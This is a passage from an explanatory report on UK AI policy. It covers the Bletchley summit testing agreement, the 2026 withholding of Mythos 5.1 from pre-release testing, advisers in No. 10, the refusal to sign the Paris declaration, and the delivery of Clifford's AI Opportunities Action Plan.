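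For the testing agreement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also names ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford told MPs there were nine companies, which is correct if Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind count as one. He said the envoys had invited the seven companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, then added Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

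### The scientific report and the next summits

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who already sat on the taskforce's advisory board, to chair it. Clifford cautiously compared the project to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. Each country would nominate experts, mostly academics without large commercial interests, and a small secretariat would help Bengio put the report together. The report would contain no new research or policy recommendations.

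Bell worried that a report needing agreement among 28 countries would be out of date by the time it was published. Clifford replied that the envoys had persuaded the other countries to hold the next summit in six months instead of a year, and that Bengio had promised to have something ready by then. An interim report came out on 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit (Buckley, 2024, *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*). The report has the clearest record of delivery of anything agreed at Bletchley.

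South Korea agreed to co-host the Seoul meeting with Britain, and France agreed to host the one after that. Clifford told MPs that both countries had accepted on the understanding that these would be AI safety summits, but that the hosts would decide the content. Britain had been free to build an agenda around its own AI goals, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicted in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* that South Korea and France would soon have the same chance.

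The countries adopted none of the more demanding ideas but agreed to discuss them again at those later meetings. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records several suggestions that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need legal force. Some delegates wanted developers to prove that a model was safe before releasing it, at least above a certain level of capability. Others wanted governments to start testing models while companies were still training them.

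The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) spent £27.7 million on the summit in the 2023 to 2024 financial year. Its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request gave the figure without a breakdown. That is about £185,000 for each of the roughly 150 participants, and more than a quarter of the taskforce's initial £100 million. The figure covers only DSIT's spending, so the full cost to the government may have been higher.

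### Complaints about the guest list and the agenda

Before the summit, critics complained that the government was too secretive and too close to the industry. On 23 October, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) objected that the public still had no guest list or detailed agenda just over a week before the event, and argued that large technology companies had "hijacked" it.

Clifford had defended the small guest list in early October. He wrote on X that only about 100 people could come because Bletchley Park had little space and the organisers wanted a focused discussion. He said the only companies invited would be those building the most powerful models, and that the aim was to scrutinise them, not to "pull up the drawbridge" behind them, as UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported.

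The final list doesn't fit that description well. It has 40 companies and related bodies, including Sony, Salesforce, Palantir and the trade association techUK. None of these four was known for building frontier models. Half of the 40 were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

The summit's list of participants has 46 academic and civil society bodies, more than it has companies. They included well-known critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, so the charge that the summit shut such groups out was too strong. The 46 also include ARIA, the public research funder that Clifford chaired, and the Blavatnik School, where Black was a fellow. Being on the list didn't guarantee access to every session, and the companies had their most important conversation with governments in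 the smaller session on the second day.

The complaint about secrecy is better supported. The government published the organisations' names only on 31 October, the day before the summit. When the Labour MP Andrew Western asked in January 2024 for the names of the people who had attended, ministers replied that they would publish a more detailed list "in due course", according to UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024).

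Critics also objected that the agenda favoured distant catastrophes over the harm AI was already doing. Mian told MPs that reports of a split between the two camps had been "massively oversold", because civil society groups and companies each worked on both kinds of risk. Clifford cited a taskforce demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class. He also rejected the charge that companies had shaped policy to suit themselves, known as regulatory capture. He argued that the summit had asked for extra scrutiny of a few very large companies and had put no new burden on small ones.

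That answer was weaker because the scrutiny was voluntary, and Clark and his colleagues spent much of the hearing on this point. The United States had just issued a detailed executive order on AI and the EU was working on its AI Act, but the King's Speech the day before the hearing, which set out the government's planned laws, had contained no AI bill. Mian said that existing regulators had the powers they needed, but he could not tell the committee whether the Electoral Commission could act against deepfakes. Clifford added that, outside frontier models, AI mostly made familiar problems bigger, so regulators needed more skills and staff before they needed more powers. Clark replied that this was worth checking rather than assuming.

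### What the companies agreed about testing

Sunak presented the testing agreement as the end of letting companies "mark their own homework", a phrase that Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quoted from his closing statement. Clifford made the case in more detail. He thought OpenAI had acted responsibly by testing GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, but said it had been able to wait because it had no serious competitor at the time. With rivals close behind, he argued, a company would now lose customers with every month of testing. He added that private companies lacked the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks needed to test for the worst dangers.

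Clifford also told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that governments should test a model in whatever form the public would get it. If a company planned to offer a chatbot, testers could use the chatbot. If customers would be able to retrain the model on their own data, testers should be able to do that too. For an open-source model, they should test the whole model. The three companies that had promised Britain access that summer were still negotiating the details, in what Clifford called very complex documents.

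Clifford told Butler that companies had agreed on the second day to give the access needed for testing before release. The statement they joined is weaker and doesn't mention access to models. In it, participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing, and governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluated frontier models. Britain's summary as chair is firmer, recording that companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models and to work with the AISI. Clifford acknowledged that, in theory, the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

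The statement gave governments a role in testing models "developed within their countries". This wording mattered later because most frontier models came from American companies, so Britain needed the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'. The statement also preserved other governments' right to protect their citizens from models in use in their own countries, but that would be little help with a model that a company had not yet offered there.

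### Mythos 5.1 and the White House

For almost three years the arrangement mostly worked as Clifford had hoped, and leading companies let the AISI test models before release. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. This was the first time the company had left the AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

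Early reports, including *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), said that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. Ruberry also wrote that people in Britain feared Washington would take over the testing of frontier AI altogether. A different explanation emerged two weeks later, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

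Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, but had said in its launch announcement that only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. This suggests that Anthropic was following Washington's wishes and had not turned against testing, though the company has not confirmed it. Clifford had warned MPs about commercial pressure to release models early, but the pressure that kept Anthropic's model from British testers seems to have come from the US government, an ally that had also joined the testing agreement.

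The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said on 12 October that the AISI would keep its early access and that he was "very confident" it could test the latest models. He was more careful when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reported these remarks but did not report any test of Mythos 5.1 by the institute.

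If Britain lost access again, it would have to rely largely on tests by the companies and the US government. The American testing body was poorly equipped to do this testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the body had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

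## Who worked on AI inside 10 Downing Street?

Henry de Zoete was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI from 2023 until July 2024. His job lasted longer than the summit envoys' and covered more subjects, but far less information about it is public. He worked alongside the Policy Unit, the private office, a data science team and more than 40 special advisers. The government has published little about which of these teams and advisers dealt with AI.

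### Henry de Zoete's job

The government's biography, *Henry De Zoete*, credits De Zoete with leading Britain's AI strategy, including the Bletchley summit and the creation of the AISI. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry De Zoete* says much the same. Both profiles are short, and neither describes a decision he made or advice he gave.

For an adviser in No. 10, "leading" probably meant coordinating, mostly by making sure that the parts of the work fitted together and matched what Sunak wanted, because other people were in charge of each part. Hogarth recruited the researchers, Ollie Ilott ran the civil servants who worked with them, and Clifford and Black negotiated with countries and companies. Sunak was the "driving force" behind the summit, according to *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, an official letter about his later job at the AI company.

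De Zoete was also adviser to the Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, a minister in the Cabinet Office. This was useful for coordination, which is much of the Cabinet Office's work. De Zoete already knew the department, having been a non-executive member of its board since 2020.

The envoys' public role had a single task and ended with the summit. De Zoete stayed in No. 10 for another eight months, long enough to work on the next summit.

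His background was more political than Clifford's or Black's. Trendall reported that he had been a special adviser to Michael Gove and then digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union.

De Zoete's civil service status in No. 10 limited what the public could find out about him. The government publishes the name and pay band of every special adviser, and the salary range of the better-paid ones. The Cabinet Office's *Special adviser data releases* (2024) shows, for example, that Sunak's chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, earned between £140,000 and £144,999. De Zoete is not on the list, so it gives no salary for him, and his absence supports Trendall's account of his status.

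De Zoete's status may also have helped him stay through the 2024 election campaign. The Cabinet Office later published the interests of 13 special advisers who had worked for Sunak in No. 10, and 11 of them had left in May. De Zoete remained until July, when Sunak left.

### How the Policy Unit and special advisers handle AI

When a department sends the Prime Minister a policy paper, the Policy Unit advises on it. The unit also reports on departments' progress and manages relations between them and No. 10, according to *Inside Government* (2024), a guide to Starmer's advisers by the lobbying firm Cavendish Consulting. Most papers on AI would have come from DSIT. Officials there could explain how a testing programme would work or what a supercomputer would cost. A special adviser in the unit could advise on the politics, such as whether the plan kept a manifesto promise or would upset the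 party's MPs.

The Institute for Government says No. 10 needs many such advisers because it has less civil service support than other parts of government and does more political work. It says they also help the Prime Minister stay connected to departments.

Disagreements between departments are harder to follow from outside. The Cabinet Office handles them in formal meetings, and the Prime Minister's aides work on them informally. Bennett School's *The Rt Hon Liam Booth-Smith* describes part of Booth-Smith's work as getting ministers and departments to agree on a small number of goals. Special advisers have no formal power over officials, so they depend on others believing that they speak for the Prime Minister. Booth-Smith now works for Anthropic, but his biography does not mention any particular dispute about AI in No. 10.

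In October 2024, none of the special advisers in Starmer's Policy Unit had a technology brief, according to Cavendish Consulting. They covered the economy, home affairs, foreign affairs, energy and climate, education, infrastructure, culture, devolution, and health and public services. AI is relevant to nearly all of these. A dispute over training models on copyrighted music would probably have gone to Muneera Lula, who covered culture. Carys Roberts, who covered energy, was the obvious person to ask about electricity for data centres, as was Tom Webb for AI in hospitals.

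Splitting AI up this way has an advantage because the health adviser knows more about hospitals than an AI specialist would. But no single political adviser in the unit would have been responsible for weighing uses of AI against each other or for following the risks of frontier models. A civil servant in the unit may have done this, but the guide would not show it because it covers only special advisers. Clifford's appointment in January 2025 partly filled the gap. His job included bringing together a team from No. 10 and DSIT.

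AI policy could also reach the Prime Minister through the private office, which is staffed by civil servants. Ilott had moved from there to the AISI. By August 2025, according to *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, he was DSIT's interim head of AI, responsible for both the AISI and the government's work on AI's opportunities. He is one career official whose influence on AI policy may have lasted longer than that of the better-known outsiders.

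### What the published lists show

The Cabinet Office publishes a yearly list of special advisers that gives each adviser's name, minister and pay band, but not the subjects they cover. The lists therefore identify nobody in No. 10 as an adviser on AI or technology under either Sunak or Starmer.

The lists are more useful for DSIT, because AI was one of its main subjects and the technology secretary's advisers would have dealt with it regularly. The table uses the 2024 list and the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2025* (2025) and *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026).

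| Date of list | Special advisers in government | Serving the Prime Minister | Serving the technology secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2024 | 128 | 45 (Sunak) | Sam Hamilton, Tom Skinner, Laura Wright |
| 31 March 2025 | 130 | 42 (Starmer) | Nicola Bartlett, Billy French, Darren Murphy |
| 31 March 2026 | 159 | 54 (Starmer) | Rebecca Bailey, Jason Beattie, Matt Bevington, Nicola Heaton, Kirsty Innes |

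DSIT's political team changed completely between each list and the next. The first change was due to the election, and the second came when Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary. Kyle moved to the Department for Business and Trade, and by March 2026 all three of his DSIT advisers were working for him there. They took whatever they had learned about AI policy with them, so DSIT depended on its civil servants and on people such as Leung for continuity.

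Leung does not appear on the 2026 list, which adds to the evidence that she had stayed on DSIT's staff.

The government discloses special advisers' meetings only if they are with newspaper and other media owners, editors or executives, according to *Special advisers transparency publications*. It also publishes the advisers' gifts and hospitality. An adviser in No. 10 could therefore meet OpenAI or Google every week without the meetings appearing in these records. The government does publish ministers' meetings with companies.

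The register of interests does not identify an AI specialist either. No entry mentions AI in the edition that Cabinet Office (2025) published for No. 10 and the Cabinet Office. The closest entry is for Ed de Minckwitz, an adviser to Dowden, who had to stay out of matters involving the software company ServiceNow and its competitors. The register includes only interests that the Permanent Secretary thought relevant enough to publish, so it is a poor guide to what people worked on.

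### Britain's negotiators at Seoul and Paris

De Zoete was Britain's co-lead negotiator for the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Neither of his biographies names the other lead. Britain co-hosted the summit with South Korea, so its negotiators had to work on the agenda as well as Britain's own position. Giving the job to someone already in No. 10 meant the government did not have to find another temporary envoy from business. Clifford had no official part in the Seoul negotiations, according to DSIT's register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, although he was still on the AISI's advisory board.

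It is less clear who negotiated for Britain before the Paris summit of February 2025. Starmer did not go, but Kyle, then technology secretary, did, according to LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025). Clifford, who had become the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser a month earlier, was also there. University of York's *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* mentions a conversation with him at the summit. That does not show he negotiated its text, and DSIT's register, which officials updated two weeks after the summit, lists no role for him at Paris.

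No. 10 said only that the government had worked with the French throughout. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Lord Vallance, answering for DSIT, also described close work with the French team but did not name the British officials. At the next summit, in India in February 2026, the Deputy Prime Minister, David Lammy, led the delegation with the AI minister, according to *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026).

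### The decision not to sign in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The European Union, the African Union and 58 countries, including China, supported it, according to Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*. The declaration called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe, secure and sustainably developed.

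Early that afternoon, the Prime Minister's spokesman would not discuss "live" talks and said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. A few hours later, No. 10 said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with harder questions about national security, as LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported. It did not say who had recommended refusing to sign, or when Starmer had decided.

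Reporters asked whether Britain was following the Americans, who had reportedly objected to the summit declaration's wording. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said. Starmer's spokesperson also said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. That claim is hard to accept at face value, since the press had reported American concerns before the summit ended, and US Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive regulation" in a speech there that day.

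Questions from peers produced no further detail. In April, Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked which words the government had wanted to remove, and Vallance offered to write to her with the "precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Lord Vallance of Balham and Baroness Kramer*, 2025). In July, the heritage minister Baroness Twycross (2025) replied by letter to another peer who had asked about the refusal. She repeated the February explanation almost word for word and did not identify any disputed wording.

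The security explanation is plausible because Britain had built its international reputation on AI around testing for serious dangers, and the Paris declaration was mostly about other things. But leaving out Britain's main concern doesn't mean the declaration contained anything Britain opposed, and the government said it agreed with much of the text. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. An objection to environmental language doesn't explain much either, because Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainable AI at the same summit, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

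Outside observers have suggested other motives for the refusal. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, thought the government wanted to stay close to the United States and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU (University of Oxford, *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*). Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* points to Starmer's domestic plans, in which AI was supposed to produce economic growth. Clifford's Action Plan had come out only a month before. The two motives are compatible, since a government counting on investment from American AI companies would have had an economic reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it left open the chance to work closely with American partners.

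American pressure on Britain to refuse the text is unproven. Both governments refused it on the same day, but no public document shows that the US government asked Britain to do so. Clifford's influence is also uncertain. He was the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the time and his plan favoured growth, but none of the official explanations mentions him.

### The data science team

No. 10 also had staff who worked with AI directly. Its data science team, 10DS, provided computing infrastructure for Hogarth's taskforce in 2023. In 2025 Starmer's chief of staff, Morgan McSweeney, set out to bring in more technical people and launched an "AI ideas" competition in Whitehall.

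*Robots at No 10* (Sylvester, 2025) reported that only 10 of the roughly 1,500 officials who took part passed the maths test. No. 10 invited them to a hackathon, an event where people build software quickly, to work on real government problems. The successful ones would join technology experts from outside government in a new group of 20 "innovation fellows" in 10DS. The first fellow was due to start at the end of April.

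Sylvester compared the scheme to efforts by Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, to bring "misfits and weirdos" into Downing Street. McSweeney preferred to call the recruits "disrupters and innovators". Unlike de Zoete and Clifford, the fellows were there to change how the government itself worked. Starmer was especially keen on software that turns a recorded interview with a social worker, doctor or probation officer into a written report. A data scientist could build or test such a tool, but ministers and their policy advisers had to decide whether to pay for it across the country and what rules its makers should follow.

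## How was the AI Opportunities Action Plan written, and what became of it?

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, commissioned the Action Plan from Matt Clifford in July 2024 and published it on 13 January 2025. Ministers promised to take forward all 50 of Clifford's recommendations, and a year later they said they had met their commitments on 38. Some of those commitments were only to take a first step, such as choosing sites for data centres that companies had yet to build. Ministers backed away from the kind of copyright reform Clifford had wanted and have not replaced it with another.

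### The commission

Kyle announced the review on 26 July, three weeks after the election. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: terms of reference* (2024) asked Clifford how Britain could build a globally competitive AI industry, and how AI could raise growth and support the government's five "missions", its main policy goals. It also asked how AI could improve people's dealings with the state, and what data, infrastructure, purchasing rules and regulation this would all need. The terms did not cover AI's dangers.

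Clifford reported to Kyle. DSIT officials helped prepare the plan and worked with Clifford on possible conflicts of interest, since he held shares in AI companies. The department also set up an AI Opportunities Unit, which later tracked the plan's delivery.

The terms provided for interviews with people in industry, universities, government, regulators and civil society. Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, later told MPs that roundtables had informed the plan but did not name the participants, according to Parallel Parliament, which also carries another answer listing investors and the public research funder UKRI among those involved. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that works on how organisations share data, noted in *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver* that it had contributed that summer.

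In its footnotes, Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) cites only August 2024 interviews with unnamed business leaders for its claims that AI assistants can free up to 20% of an employee's time and that AI can cut the time needed to produce some professional documents by 20 to 80%. Its estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 comes from a study of Google's impact in Britain by the consultancy Public First. These sources are weak support for some of the plan's biggest claims, though Clifford may have had better evidence that he did not cite.

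### Between September and January

DSIT's register of Clifford's appointments lists him as lead reviewer for just over six weeks, from 22 July to 3 September 2024. That fits the original timetable, since a UK government press release had said he would deliver his recommendations in September. The plan came out almost 19 weeks after his appointment ended.

Work on the plan clearly continued in late 2024. On 5 November Kyle told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that Clifford was "doing a piece of work" on the plan and would report "in due course", and that he himself was already preparing to respond to some of the recommendations (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Several of the plan's footnotes give 15 October as the access date for their sources, and one gives 3 December, three months after Clifford's appointment had supposedly ended.

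The register lists no appointment that would cover this later work. Clifford's only DSIT post at the time was his seat on the AISI's advisory board. He may have delivered a draft on time and then helped officials revise it, or the register may have the wrong end date.

In two questions in February 2025, MPs asked whether DSIT had edited the plan and whether it had requested changes. In answers recorded by Parallel Parliament, Clark replied to both that the plan was an independent report and that Clifford had "regularly updated ministers on progress before submitting the final plan". She did not say whether the department had asked for changes.

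Ministers have not explained the delay. The most likely reason is that they wanted to publish the plan with a full response, which needed other departments' agreement and some idea of how much money was available. The Budget came at the end of October. When peers asked Kyle for dates, he said it would be wrong to give timescales for plans he had not yet announced.

### What Clifford recommended

Thirty of the 50 recommendations cover the computing power, data, skilled people and regulation that AI needs. Another 19 are about getting public services and businesses to use it. The last, which has its own section, is about British companies at the frontier of AI.

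Clifford wanted the government to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies, at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected each pound to buy about eight times as much computing by then, which implies spending roughly two and a half times as much on chips. He also wanted programme directors who could give large amounts of computing to a few important projects, because dividing it among many would achieve little.

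Private companies would provide most of the rest. Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get faster planning decisions and easier access to electricity. He suggested putting them in former industrial towns and coastal Scotland, and named Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as a possible pilot.

Labour had already promised a National Data Library in its manifesto. Clifford suggested what should go into it, starting with at least five valuable public datasets. He thought the government should decide what new data to collect as well as open up what it had.

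He recommended an approach called "Scan, Pilot, Scale" for public services. Officials would keep track of what AI could do, test promising tools quickly and cheaply, and then use central funding to spread the successful ones. To hire people who could do this, the government would set pay for technical AI jobs at no less than 75% of the private sector rate.

Clifford suggested that if regulators proved too cautious, ministers could create a central body with the power to license trials of AI products, override the normal rules for a sector and accept liability for the risks.

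### What accepting all 50 meant

Starmer endorsed the plan on the day it appeared, and in June 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was "accepting all 50 recommendations" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). But in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), ministers wrote "Agree" beside 47 recommendations and "Partially agree" beside two. Beside the remaining one, on copyright, they wrote only that they had launched a consultation.

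Ministers partly agreed to two recommendations, one on a collection of British media that AI companies could license for training and the other on visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. They replied that graduates whose universities were not on the list for one visa scheme could apply through others.

Even "Agree" often meant agreeing to something smaller, as the examples in the table show.

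| Recommendation | What Clifford wanted | What ministers agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 10-year investment commitment for AI infrastructure | Publish a 10-year roadmap for computing |
| 7 | Rapid identification of at least five public datasets | Explore how to take the idea forward |
| 28 | A requirement for all regulators to report yearly on how they had enabled AI innovation | Request reports from regulators with significant AI activities |
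| 36 | Pay of at least 75% of the private sector rate for AI jobs | Build on existing teams' hiring, with no mention of pay |
| 42 | Compulsory sharing and reuse of government code | Share and reuse code "whenever appropriate" |
| 50 | A unit able to invest directly in AI companies | A "function" to help companies with computing, data and recruitment, with no mention of direct investment |

The government's acceptance of an outsider's whole report was a political promise with no legal force. It gave the new government a ready-made AI programme with a respected investor's name on it, but it came with no money, and ministers left most funding decisions to the 2025 Spending Review. They also had not worked out what the recommendations would do. Clark told MPs that the government would assess the impact of each one shortly before introducing it.

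Full acceptance is also less surprising because ministers had followed the work for months and Clifford had ample opportunity to learn what they would agree to. On the day Kyle published the plan, Clifford became the Prime Minister's adviser on carrying it out.

### The official count

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, published on 29 January 2026, gives the figure of 38 out of 50. An online dashboard shows progress on each action. The data science team in No. 10 built the dashboard, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, so the government was assessing its own progress.

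The government claimed to have "met our commitments" on 38 actions, but its commitments were often smaller than the recommendations. For example, DSIT had agreed to "scope" a faster way of buying AI, which it could do without speeding up any purchases.

Outside assessments were fairly favourable. The trade body techUK saw particularly notable progress on the foundations. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in its *AI report card update* (2026), graded the result "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and pointed out that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. Both started from the official count and did not independently check whether each action was complete.

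Britain's public computing power grew from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: infographic* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The 2025 figure is 5% of the 2030 target of 420 exaflops. The supercomputer Isambard-AI opened in Bristol in July 2025, but the project dates from 2023, when Hogarth's taskforce helped to launch it. Ministers have committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power, and in January 2026 they promised to increase the capacity of Cambridge's supercomputer sixfold by the spring.

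The best-known result in public services also came from work that began before the plan. A third of the NHS's chest X-rays, about 2.4 million scans, now go through AI tools paid for by the AI Diagnostic Fund. Clifford had cited the £21 million fund in the plan as an example of AI already in use. The number of scans shows that hospitals use the tools widely, but not how many patients got an earlier or more accurate diagnosis.

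Newer tools were still in limited use in January 2026. Minute, which writes up meetings, supported 1,000 officials in 22 local councils. Extract, which turns old planning documents into usable data, was due to reach every council that spring. The government had also delivered a million free AI courses, though the number of courses is weak evidence of what people learned.

In response to Clifford's call for "AI Sector Champions", the government appointed eight champions for different industries. They set out their recommendations in the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026). That completes the action as Clifford described it, but businesses and ministers still have to act on the recommendations.

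### Growth Zones on paper and on the ground

By January 2026 the government had designated five AI Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, Lanarkshire, the North East, North Wales and South Wales. It credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, but acknowledged that it still had to take them "from designation to delivery".

The North East zone is a good reason to be cautious about the investment figures. In September 2025 ministers said it could attract up to £20 billion. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption asked DSIT about this under the Freedom of Information Act and learned that no company had committed the money (*Zoned Out*, 2026). The figure was an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. The Substack writer EuropeanPowell, who advised on the group's research, adds in *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026) that ten large data centres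 in the region had received planning permission six months before the zone existed and that nobody planned to build others.

If the £28.2 billion total includes this estimate, most of it was uncommitted. The £68 billion of investment that, by the government's count, companies had pledged since January 2025 is also uncertain, because companies may not build everything they pledged.

Plans for the Lanarkshire zone were firmer by August 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) announced that the computer company Dell was setting up a Scottish base as part of the project.

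### From recommendation 50 to a chip company

Clifford's last recommendation was to create a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to secure Britain a stake in frontier AI. He argued that private investors alone would not fund a new challenger to the leading companies, and pointed to how Japan and Singapore had built up industries in the 1960s. The unit would invest in companies, form joint ventures and help find computing power, data and staff. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the technology developed.

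The official response of January 2025 left out direct investment, but the government kept the idea, and a year later the unit had up to £500 million. At first it spent mainly on supporting research, including £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium building a dataset for drug discovery. It also gave computing time to a University of Cambridge project that models new materials.

Ministers chose James Wise of the investment firm Balderton Capital to chair the unit and planned a second phase from April 2026 that would focus on investing in companies. Burnham's government kept the unit going. In October the new Chancellor, John Healey, added £60 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced that on 11 November the unit and the British Business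 Bank, a state-owned lender and investor, backed Fractile, which designs AI chips in Bristol and London.

The government built what Clifford had asked for in just under two years, but it is unclear whether it will produce a "national champion". British AI companies raised £6 billion in 2025, 12 times the unit's original budget. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee in July 2026 that Britain was not trying to spend a huge amount of public money on a frontier language model and would concentrate on fields such as drug discovery, new materials and computer vision. Clifford had mentioned AI for science as a promising field, but he had also wanted companies at the frontier of the models everyone was already using.

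### The copyright recommendation

Training an AI model usually means copying vast numbers of texts, pictures or recordings. British copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of such material, but only for non-commercial research. The EU also allows commercial uses unless the copyright holder has opted out. Clifford urged ministers to make Britain's rules "at least as competitive" as the EU's. He argued that legal uncertainty was holding back both AI companies and the creative industries.

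Ministers had moved before they published his advice. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a consultation opened on 17 December 2024, almost four weeks before the plan came out. As DLA Piper (2026) explains, it offered four choices:

- leave the law alone;
- require a licence in every case;
- allow data mining with no opt-out;
- allow data mining with an opt-out, supported by rules on transparency.

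The government preferred the last, which was also the closest to the EU system that Clifford had praised. It argued, and repeated in its *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment*, that existing law gave artists too little control and too little information about how companies used their work, and gave AI developers too little access.

Artists and publishers objected to the opt-out, under which a songwriter who does nothing has in effect given permission. Stevens & Bolton's *AI and copyright* (2026) reports that the creative industries told the government this was unfair and would not work in practice. Paul McCartney and Elton John also opposed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

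Parliament then used the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to require a report on the subject. When ministers published it on 18 March 2026, they withdrew their support for the opt-out and chose none of the other options, saying that the evidence was weak and that other countries were taking different approaches. A week earlier, the House of Lords had wanted AI companies to get licences and be required to disclose their training material, and had opposed an exception for commercial data mining, according to HSF Kramer's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*.

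Campaigners had stopped the change they feared without winning the protections they wanted. More than 10,000 people signed Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, for a legal duty on AI companies to disclose the works they train on. According to the petition page, the government replied in August 2026 by pointing to a review of best practice. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister to ask who was now in charge of the policy. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she complained that ministers had still not said what regulation they intended.

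A related recommendation, which ministers had accepted only in part, has made more progress. Clifford's proposed collection of licensed British media became the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural works. By January 2026 it was running a pilot with 12 institutions, including the National Archives and the Natural History Museum. The exchange was easier to agree on because the owners of the works choose whether to take part.

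### How much attention did the plan pay to risk?

The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025), found that the plan tilted strongly towards growth. Clifford recommended more money for the AISI and for tools that check whether AI systems work as their makers claim. He also wanted ministers to say quickly how they would regulate frontier models. But he gave these matters little space and warned against "blocking the path" to AI's benefits.

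In the plan's defence, Kyle had asked for a plan about opportunities, and Britain already had an institute, the AISI, working on the dangers. In the government's response, ministers went further than Clifford had. They promised to consult on a law covering the most powerful models and said they intended to give the AISI a basis in law.

The AISI then received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review and another £120 million in October 2026. Legislation has been slower, and the regulation chapter of the one-year report mentions neither the consultation nor a statutory footing.

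### Electricity, local consent and American companies

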